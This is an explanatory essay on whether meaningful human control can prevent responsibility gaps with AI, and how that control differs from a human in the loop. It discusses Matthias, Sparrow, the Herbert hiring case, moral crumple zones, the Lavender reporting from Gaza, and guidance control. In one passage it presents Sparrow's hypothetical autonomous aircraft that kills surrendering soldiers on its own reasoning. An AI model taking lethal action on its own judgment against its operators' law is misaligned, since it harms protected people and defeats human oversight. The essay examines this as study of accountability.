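# Can Meaningful Human Control Prevent Responsibility Gaps, and How Does It Differ from Having a Human in the Loop?

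## What is a responsibility gap, and why was human control proposed as the remedy?

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no human meets the conditions for responsibility. The term entered philosophy in 2004, in a discussion of machines that learn that has since expanded to cars, medical software, welfare offices and weapons. Meaningful human control is one proposal for preventing such gaps. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, during a dispute about autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers later tried to develop it into a theory. Roughly, it means the kind of control that supports human responsibility for what a system does, which requires more than being present or having causal influence.

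In a hypothetical case, a hospital installs infusion pumps that set and adjust each patient's painkiller dose. The pumps keep learning on the ward from patients' pulse, breathing and reported pain. For some months most of the patients are young people recovering from knee surgery, and the software learns to raise doses faster than it did when new. A pump then gives an elderly man too much, and he dies. The nurse on duty followed the hospital's protocol, and her screen showed nothing unusual until it was too late. The programmers had tested the software on thousands of patient records, and the faster dosing developed only after the pump was in use. The managers bought an approved device and trained their staff to use it. The regulator's examiners applied the best standards they had. The man's family wants to know who is to blame, but each of these people has a good excuse.

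The excuses work because people ordinarily blame someone only if she meets two conditions. The first is control, which means that she could have acted otherwise and that what she did made a difference to the outcome. The second is knowledge, which philosophers call the epistemic condition. She must have known, or been able to know and been expected to know, the morally relevant facts about what she was doing. The nurse could have stopped the pump but had no reason to think she should. The programmers understood how the pump learned but did not control it that night. Because the second condition covers what a person should have known, ignorance creates a gap only when it is reasonable. A nurse who had slept through an alarm could not use ignorance as an excuse.

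### Two arguments from machines that act on their own

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines, for which responsibility follows control. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. People bear less responsibility when they have less control. In his example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle drops into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

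Learning machines upset this arrangement because no manual can specify what they will do. Matthias took the example of a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. Errors are part of how such a system improves, so its makers have to permit them. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the best possible overall, but the proof gives no clue to what a particular lift will do on a particular morning. The argument runs:

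1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. If a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator has that much knowledge and control.
3. So there are harms done by such machines for which nobody is responsible.

Society must then either use learning machines and accept that no human is responsible for some of what they do, or keep responsibility intact by not using them. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up the machines, because simpler programs cannot manage tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to change.

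The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is more secure for some machines than for others. It is most secure for a system like the lifts, whose behaviour keeps changing while people ride in them. A neural network that its makers fix before release is still hard to interpret, but testers can try it on many inputs and expect the same network to be used in service. Even for the lifts, Matthias granted in a footnote that a manufacturer who sold them without a proper warning might be responsible for selling them. The manufacturer can be to blame for releasing a risky machine even if nobody is to blame for the half hour on the 34th floor.

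Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built a related worry into an argument against a class of weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes, so Sparrow asked who should stand trial:

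1. It is a condition of fighting a war justly that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a weapon chooses its own targets, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon.
3. The designers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because a machine that learns and chooses may do things they could neither predict nor control.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine which targets the machine chose.
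5. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defended the first premise by appeal to respect, arguing that an enemy's life is worth enough that somebody should answer for taking it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to learn who did so and why. He added that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits, which would predictably worsen how armies fight. He allowed for accidents, so the condition rules out a weapon only if its nature typically leaves nobody responsible.

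The step about the officer is the least secure. Officers who order long-range artillery fire accept that shells may stray and are held responsible for the people the shells kill, and the same could apply to officers who deploy robots. Sparrow replied that a weapon which selects its own targets is not merely inaccurate, and he compared it to a child soldier. Children can choose and act well enough that their commander does not really control them, yet they are too young to bear responsibility for what they do. He thought machines were likely to reach a similar condition and remain in it. But he conceded that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious", and that the weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the officer to be responsible for them. Anyone who thinks a machine's autonomy is only unpredictability can reject the fourth premise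 and blame the officer.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were chiefly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only part of what people want when they ask who is responsible. They distinguish four gaps and trace each to its own causes.

Culpability means being fairly open to blame for a wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a culpability gap with a crash involving an automated car. A driver sits at the wheel, one company built the car, another supplied its digital systems, a third may have supplied the machine learning, and other motorists' driving provided data. Public agencies set the standards, manage the traffic and license the drivers. The crash was avoidable, but no single person could have predicted or prevented it. The gap arises because many people are involved and because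 learning software makes their joint product opaque and hard to foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci feared that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

Accountability, a milder form of responsibility, is the duty to explain one's decisions. People owe moral accountability to one another in everyday and professional life. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why the system classed a scan as positive, and the system's designers may not be able to explain it much better. This can happen because the system is technically opaque or because of commercial secrecy, since companies often don't tell users how a product works even when their own engineers understand it. An accountability gap can therefore appear even when nobody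 has done anything wrong and the diagnosis is right.

Officials owe more formal explanations to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them and pass judgement. The gap in public accountability comes largely from a shift in who makes the decisions. Case workers who met citizens face to face used to have wide discretion. Much of that discretion now lies with the programmers who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain why the systems they built to allocate welfare benefits in some US states had gone wrong.

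Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and to see that a system serves the right goals. It can be missing before anything has gone wrong. Sometimes people do not recognise the duty. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy or political freedom are somebody else's job. Other people know the duty but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers may understand the laws of war but have too little training on a new weapon, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors to use it in a certain way.

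A remedy for one of these gaps may leave another open. Suppose that, a month after the death on the ward, investigators obtain software that reconstructs exactly why the pump raised the dose. The hospital can now explain the death to the family, but the explanation came too late to help the nurse foresee the overdose. A compensation scheme that pays without proof of fault would also help the family, but it would not settle who is to blame. Active responsibility is especially important because it can close other gaps in advance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a commander who has enough training to know that a weapon is unpredictable but sends it on a mission anyway, where it unlawfully kills civilians. Because of that training, the commander cannot plead ignorance, even though the weapon is still unpredictable.

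### Gaps without learning machines

Large organisations made responsibility unclear long before machine learning. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to say who should answer for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996.

Scholars disagree about whether nobody may be responsible when many people contribute to a harm, or whether the responsible people are only hard to identify. Lauwaert and Oimann, who doubt that artificial intelligence need create a responsibility gap, discuss the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. It capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another crew member had not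 checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. They think several people were responsible, and the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what, and how far. In a true gap, nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, hold that bureaucracies and corporations can create gaps in culpability by themselves.

The two positions can be reconciled, because the answer depends on what each contributor did. On the ferry, people neglected their duties, and they are still to blame even though they share the blame. But harm can also result from contributions that are each innocent. Public agencies exchange far more data than they used to, and a citizen may lose a benefit because small inaccuracies entered her file at several points, each too minor to count as negligence. There may then be no one to blame, even if the process involved no learning software. The death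 on the ward is the same kind of case. Learning software gives people more reasonable excuses, because it makes harm harder to foresee even for those who are careful.

Examining the machine alone is therefore often a mistake. Writers on the subject use the term "socio-technical system" for the machine together with the people, organisations, rules and surroundings in which it works. A responsibility gap is a feature of this whole system, and a remedy may have to change any part of it.

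### How human control became the remedy

If gaps open because nobody had enough control and knowledge, the obvious remedy is to put a person back in charge. Her role is usually described by her place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human is in the loop if she must approve each action, as when a nurse confirms every dose change before a pump makes it. She is on the loop if the pump changes the dose by itself while she watches and can stop it. The human is off the loop if the pump runs through the night and nobody takes part. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, calls this "out of the loop". It also counts a weapon as effectively out of the loop if a person supervises it but the supervision is very limited, so people who used these terms could already see in 2012 that a supervisor's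 place in the loop did not settle how much she controlled.

Matthias and Sparrow had both considered human supervision and doubted that it would solve the problem. Matthias gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. An expert who checked every result could take responsibility for the diagnoses, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. Sparrow accepted that human approval of each lethal decision would avoid his dilemma "in the short-to-medium term". He predicted that this arrangement would not last, because combat was becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy could attack the communication links. He also noted that a person's approval can depend entirely on the machine's judgment, as when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has labelled hostile.

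The phrase "meaningful human control" came from outside philosophy, from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control, and Article 36 pressed the UK government on that promise. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The promise and the note could both be true if "control" meant only that a human sets the parameters of a mission, which is always the case. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) rejected that reading and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

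Article 36 gave the phrase "meaningful human control" some content from the start by listing three requirements: the people planning and carrying out an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects; a human must take a positive action to begin the attack; and those planning and carrying it out must be accountable for what follows. But the organisation presented the list as open-ended, and did not say how much information was adequate or how long before the strike the human could act.

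Even so, governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". In May 2014 they met in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, the main point of common ground was meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. Article 36 (2014) had urged states to accept the principle before working through the details.

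The looseness of the phrase "meaningful human control" was useful. States that would not support a ban could accept a demand for control, because it left room for some autonomous functions, and they could postpone the dispute over how to define autonomy. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues give both as reasons for the phrase's success in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024), and add that non-specialists understand it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that treaties on the conduct of war already rely on undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". Roff and Moyes (a managing partner of Article 36) acknowledged in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that the word "meaningful" served mainly to signal that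 the concept still needed a collective definition.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding slogan, or lead to bad policy if negotiators built on it. They identified two incompatible interpretations, and delegates who held either one could endorse the phrase. Some saw meaningful human control as a way to keep weapons within the existing laws of war. Others wanted a new rule, under which a weapon could be illegal even if it complied with all the existing ones.

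Horowitz and Scharre also named the chief motive behind the principle, the fear that a weapon might strike the wrong target and no human would answer for it. This is close to Sparrow's worry, but it was never the campaigners' only reason. Article 36 had also argued that the laws of war call for moral judgement, for instance in weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and that such judgement has to come from people. When philosophers adopted the phrase, they focused on responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control: tracking, which concerns how a system responds to human reasons, and tracing, which concerns whether its behaviour leads back to a suitable person. In work with Abbink in 2024, both still described the precise meaning of the term as an open question.

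## Why is a person in the loop not necessarily in control?

Horowitz and Scharre use an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro and from Article 36 to explain what the word "meaningful" should exclude. A person sits in a room and has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. She is in the loop in the strictest sense, since the weapon cannot fire without her. But she does not know what makes the light come on, where the weapon points or whom it will hit. If she refused to press the button, she would not know what she had prevented.

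Horowitz and Scharre thought a person could be in control even when a machine supplies all their information. They compared the person with the button to a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. Everything the pilot learns about the target comes from sensors and computers, and he may have only seconds to decide. They considered him in control because he combines the readings with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether it is lawful and appropriate to fire, which the person with the button does not do.

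Sparrow had used a nearly identical example of a pilot to argue the opposite, that a human's approval can depend entirely on a machine's judgement. Who is right depends on what else the pilot knows. If he sees only an icon marked "hostile", he is little better off than the operator with the light. If he also knows that no civilian flights cross the area, and how often the computer mislabels an aircraft, he has some basis for doubting the icon.

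Horowitz and Scharre thought a person has enough information when she can make an informed decision about whether her action is lawful, and that demanding more is unrealistic. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre said soldiers had lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They also described control without individual approvals. At least 30 countries had defences that could shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human could react. The operators set the rules of engagement, decided when to switch the defences on, and watched so that they could switch them off. If these operators had control, then control does not always require approving each action, and approval is not sufficient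 for control when the person lacks the information to judge whether the action is lawful.

### Influence without control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave more general reasons why being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not other parts that matter more morally. Suppose the nurse on the ward with the learning pumps has to confirm every change of dose. She can block a dose, but she cannot change what the software counts as a sign of pain, which the company's engineers decided. She may also have too little information or too few options. Her screen might show the new dose without the reason for it, and only let her confirm the change or postpone it for five minutes.

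A person can make a large and deliberate contribution and still lack control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention people who do not have the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, and people who are not in a position to understand what the system can really do. A driver who switches on an automated mode acts intentionally, and the car would not drive itself if she didn't. But if the manufacturer's advertising has wrongly convinced her that the car will stop for a stationary lorry, she has misjudged what it will do.

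Organisations can also give someone a task that no human could do well. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, point out that rules can nominally put a driver in control even when the job exceeds human cognitive ability, because people with too little to do almost inevitably stop paying attention. They argue that a driver who never had a fair opportunity to meet her obligations is less to blame for a crash.

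The law distinguishes causing a harm from being to blame for it. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for damage its product caused without finding that anyone there knew of the danger. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that a state cannot make an officer culpable merely by naming him as the person responsible for an autonomous weapon. If he lacked the relevant control, convicting him would be unfair and probably difficult.

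The problem arises in science as well as in weapons and vehicles. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) starts from the same observation, that a person can be in the loop without influencing a system or understanding it. One of its examples is a neural network that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "not cancer" using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. A scientist could approve every result, and find most of them correct, without realising that the network was not detecting tumours.

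### What Herbert knew

A hiring example shows what knowledge a person in the loop can lack. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical human resources manager, Herbert, who decides which applicants his company will consider for a senior post. If Herbert rejected April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, he would clearly be to blame. Suppose instead that he uses a decision support system, software that recommends a decision for a human to make or approve. The system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women, but it gives Herbert no reasons. Because a trustworthy body has accredited the system, he justifiably believes that it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

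Herbert had the power people usually have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. He could have kept April on the list, and the system could not have overruled him. He knew he was rejecting her, but he did not know he was discriminating against her and had no way of finding out.

Baum and colleagues express this difference by saying that people are responsible for actions "under a description". In their example, someone flips a light switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are all true descriptions of her one action. She could know that the first two applied, but could not have foreseen the third, so she is not directly to blame for the death. Their version of the epistemic condition is that an agent is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know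 it under the relevant descriptions.

Almost any wrong act has some harmless description, but that does not by itself excuse the person who does it, because the epistemic condition concerns the description that makes the act wrong. A burglar can be described as opening a window, but he also knows that he is breaking into a house. Baum and colleagues give no general rule for deciding which descriptions are relevant, though they suggest that a person's role helps to settle it. There is little doubt in Herbert's case, because his job includes choosing applicants fairly and April's complaint is that he did not.

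As Baum and colleagues describe the case, Herbert is not culpable, because he was not in a position to know the fact that made the rejection wrong, and his ignorance was not his fault. They add that April's situation still differs from that of someone harmed by a natural disaster, because many people helped build and use the system that wronged her. She can reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and make amends, even if none of them is to blame.

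Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separately considers whether Herbert can explain the decision. Herbert can tell April that he relied on an accredited system, but not why it ranked her so low, which is what she wants to know. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert has become a messenger who delivers the system's verdict. This may be slightly too strong, because Herbert can still explain his own decision to trust the software, and an investigator could ask whether he had good grounds for it. But he lacks the reasons for rejecting April in particular, which leaves an accountability gap.

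The case against equating intervention with control now looks like this:

1. Meaningful human control is the kind of control that supports a person's responsibility for what a system does.
2. A person is not culpable for a harm if she reasonably lacked knowledge of the facts that made her action wrong.
3. The power to approve or block an action does not provide that knowledge.
4. So a person can have the power to intervene and still lack the control needed for culpability.

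In ordinary speech, it is reasonable to say that Herbert controlled the outcome and only lacked knowledge. Baum and colleagues also treat knowledge and control as separate conditions of responsibility. Whether Herbert had control therefore depends mostly on what the word means. If it means only the power to change an outcome, a person can have control without being to blame, so a law that guarantees only this power will not prevent culpability gaps.

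### Would it help to overrule the system?

Baum and colleagues add a disagreement to the example, in case Herbert seems to have given up too easily. Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among his top three candidates. She has excellent grades from Yale, more relevant experience than most applicants, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, and his own reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive.

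Baum and colleagues think that whatever he does now is arbitrary. He may wrong April by following the system or harm the company by overruling it, and he cannot even steer his decision towards his own goal of finding the best candidate. They generalize this into a dilemma for anyone who wants to put a human in charge of an unexplained system. The system adds nothing when the human agrees with its recommendation or has conclusive reasons of her own, and when it could improve her decision, she cannot tell whether to trust it.

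One reply is that Herbert should follow the system if it has been right far more often than he has. Baum and colleagues accept this for some cases, but note that the two records may be equally good, and that it can be hard to find out whether a hiring decision succeeded. This is a larger concession than they suggest. People often have good reason to defer to an expert whose reasoning they cannot follow, as most patients do with a surgeon, and it would be odd to call their choices arbitrary. But Herbert's good reasons for deferring do not make him aware of the discrimination, and they are part of his excuse.

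Baum and colleagues propose that such systems should give their users reasons. If Herbert learned that the system had counted April's race against her, he would know that following its advice was discriminatory. If the system instead cited her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he would need to recognise that the university was historically Black and her neighbourhood mostly Black to see the discrimination. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations will not always give a person the knowledge he needs, but they think explanations would often make him suspicious enough to look further.

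### When ignorance is no excuse

The most serious objection to this argument is that people can be to blame for not knowing, like the nurse who sleeps through an alarm. Suppose the supplier had warned every customer by letter that the software ranked Black women below equally qualified applicants. If Herbert read the letter and carried on as before, he was in a position to know what he was doing and is directly to blame. If he deleted it unread because he found such letters tedious, he did not know about the bias when he rejected April, but he is responsible for his ignorance.

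Baum and colleagues call this indirect responsibility. A person is indirectly responsible for an outcome when she is directly responsible for something else that led to it, such as failing to stay informed. Blame for the rejection then goes back to Herbert's earlier choice to delete the letter.

Most real cases fall between the Herbert who had no warning and the one who ignored it. He may have received no written warning, but after two years of using the system he may have rejected dozens of well-qualified Black women on its advice. Baum and colleagues observe that someone in the loop is well placed to notice bias in a system's recommendations. An excuse that was good in his first week could therefore weaken with every month of use. But they also point out that unproblematic overall statistics can hide bias, and that companies often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation.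 If Herbert had never learned that software can discriminate, the fault may lie with whoever should have trained him.

The objection succeeds against the view that ignorance always excuses. But it does not show that being in the loop is enough. The careless Herbert is culpable because he ignored a warning, and his place in the loop was the same in both stories.

Power and knowledge can come apart in either direction, as these cases illustrate:

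| | Knows the relevant facts | Does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| **Can intervene** | A nurse sees that a pump is giving too much painkiller, and can stop it. | Herbert can keep April on the list, but does not know that the system is biased. |
| **Cannot intervene** | A nurse sees that a pump is giving too much painkiller, but only a doctor's code will stop it. | The maker of Matthias's lift does not know that it will strand an executive that morning, and cannot prevent it. |

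Only the nurse who can stop the pump has both the power and the knowledge to be directly to blame if she lets the overdose continue. The nurse without the code still has duties, such as calling the doctor, but she is not to blame for failing to press a button that would not have worked. The table records only what people know at the time, so Herbert belongs in the same cell whether he deleted the letter or never received one. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out why he did not know.

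### Blame for the nearest person

Baum and colleagues nevertheless favour keeping a human in the loop for many decisions. One reason is that when dozens of people have contributed to a system, the person who made the final decision is easy to identify as a candidate for blame. This is useful if she had what she needed to decide well, but dangerous if she did not, because the public will identify her just as easily.

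In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame when a whole system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while harming the person nearest to it.

Her clearest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. The plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal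 with it. But within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators could turn off the pumps, just as the person in the room can press the button, but their instruments misled them about what they were doing.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the automatic system passed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated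 on the pilots.

This example supports Elish's argument less well than Three Mile Island does, because she accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. She argues that the automation had left them badly prepared to use that information. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Their lack of practice is a reason to blame them less, and to blame others as well, but they were not in the same position as someone who had no relevant information.

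A moral crumple zone differs from a scapegoat in that nobody has to choose who takes the blame, because rules can assign it unintentionally. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

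Operators sometimes escape blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen wrongly showed that the machine had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated it. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the days after a widely reported accident, before anyone has had time to investigate it.

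Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her work shows that this kind of misplaced blame occurs, but not how common it is. It also concerns whom the press and the public blame, which may not be who deserves it. She does not deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her point matters for responsibility gaps because people can easily overlook a gap once they have found someone to blame. A company that puts a poorly informed employee in the loop may give the public someone to blame without making anyone more culpable.

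### Approvals in twenty seconds

A disputed recent example of a human in the loop comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a program that the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with such tools told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They also said the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had marked someone or examining the underlying intelligence.

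One of the officers said humans often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers knew that the program made what the army regarded as errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with a loose connection or no connection to an armed group.

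If this account is right, the check was short and could not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. Checking that a target was male would reveal only whether the program had marked a woman by mistake. The officer would know that he was approving an attack on a man whom Lavender had marked, but not whether that man was a combatant, the fact that matters most in deciding whether the attack is lawful. More time would have helped him only if he used it to look at the evidence.

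The officers' position still differs from that of the Herbert who had no warning. They did not know which targets were mistakes, but they knew that about one in ten was. An officer who approves a target without looking at the evidence therefore knows he is taking a substantial risk of attacking the wrong person, and he can be culpable for that. The commanders who decided that such checks were unnecessary would also bear much of the blame. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned, a person may control one step while somebody else controls the steps that matter more. An officer could refuse a name, but he did not decide how many names the army would accept or how carefully it would check them. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972, that because the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, thousands of separate approvals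 can each look defensible while nobody judges their combined effect.

The Israeli military rejected the account on the day the investigation appeared, denying that it used artificial intelligence to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). It called Lavender a database and said, in a statement quoted by The Conversation, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Four days later, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024).

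Despite the military's denial, its account and Abraham's both include software that processes intelligence about possible targets and a human who must approve each one. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says the real disagreement is whether analysts properly vetted the targets after the software's first pass. The military's statement describes what analysts must do, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers ignored the rule or their commanders relaxed it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

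Even a conscientious analyst depends on the quality of the information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who checked a recommendation only against the same data could miss a mistake even after an hour of review. To judge whether the officers who approved strikes had meaningful control, an investigator would need to know what independent evidence they saw, how much time they had to review it, and what happened to officers who refused approval.

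## What do tracking and tracing require?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control over a system depends on more than what happens when someone approves an action. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires the behaviour to lead back to someone who understands the system and her own responsibility for it. They adapted both conditions from a theory of ordinary human action that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

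### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza argued that someone can control what she does even if she could not have done anything else, contrary to the usual assumption. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) explains why with the example of a driver who steers her car to the right in the ordinary way. Unknown to her, the steering has a fault that would have sent the car right even if she had tried to go in another direction. She never tries, so the fault makes no difference. She could not have taken the car anywhere else, but she still guides it to the right, which is different from sending it there by sneezing. Fischer and Ravizza called this guidance control and argued that responsibility does not also require the power to do otherwise.

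A right to override a machine is a power to do otherwise. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, that power matters less than the kind of process that produced the action.

A person has guidance control of an action, in the definition that Todd and Tognazzini (2008) give in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, if and only if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" means little more than the way she came to act, such as deliberation or habit. With that way of acting held fixed, the definition requires three things:

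1. She would recognise good reasons to act differently, some of them moral, in a range of possible situations that form an understandable pattern.
2. In at least one possible situation, she would recognise such a reason and act on it.
3. The mechanism is her own.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the first requirement with a concert ticket that costs $50. A buyer who would see that $5 million was too much to pay is receptive to reasons. But if she would not also see that $6 million was too much, her pattern of recognition makes no sense, and it would be hard to say she has control.

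The second requirement is deliberately weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, many ordinary wrongdoers ignore good reasons to behave better, so a theory that required people to act on every such reason would excuse them all. Fischer and Ravizza held that anyone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. One possible situation in which the person acts on such a reason is therefore enough to meet the requirement.

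Responsiveness to reasons is meant to exclude cases such as phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who could safely rescue someone in the street. She knows she should go out, but her fear makes it extremely difficult. The definition may not excuse her, because Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person who can act on one reason to do something can act on any reason to do it. On that view, if she would run into the street to escape a fire, she can also go out to rescue someone. Many critics reject this inference, and Fischer has said he could give it up without losing his main conclusions.

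The ownership condition rules out manipulation. Someone who secretly stimulated a woman's brain could make her respond sensibly to reasons, but the decisions would not be hers. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random and has chosen to rely on it, so she cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

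### From one mind to a socio-technical system

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with what happens inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their theory to people who act through machines. They draw on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a person's mind can extend into the tools she uses. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism by which people act, one can ask whether the whole socio-technical system responds to reasons, which they call tracking, and whether anyone owns what it does, which they call tracing.

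Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning that they think a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation. Their theory therefore allows someone to be responsible for a decision that partly takes place in a computer. Some other philosophers believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape the influence of prior causes. Machines lack this power, so on this view, handing a decision to a machine might in itself remove human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that Fischer and Ravizza's theory is a promising basis for an account of control, not that it is the best general theory of responsibility.

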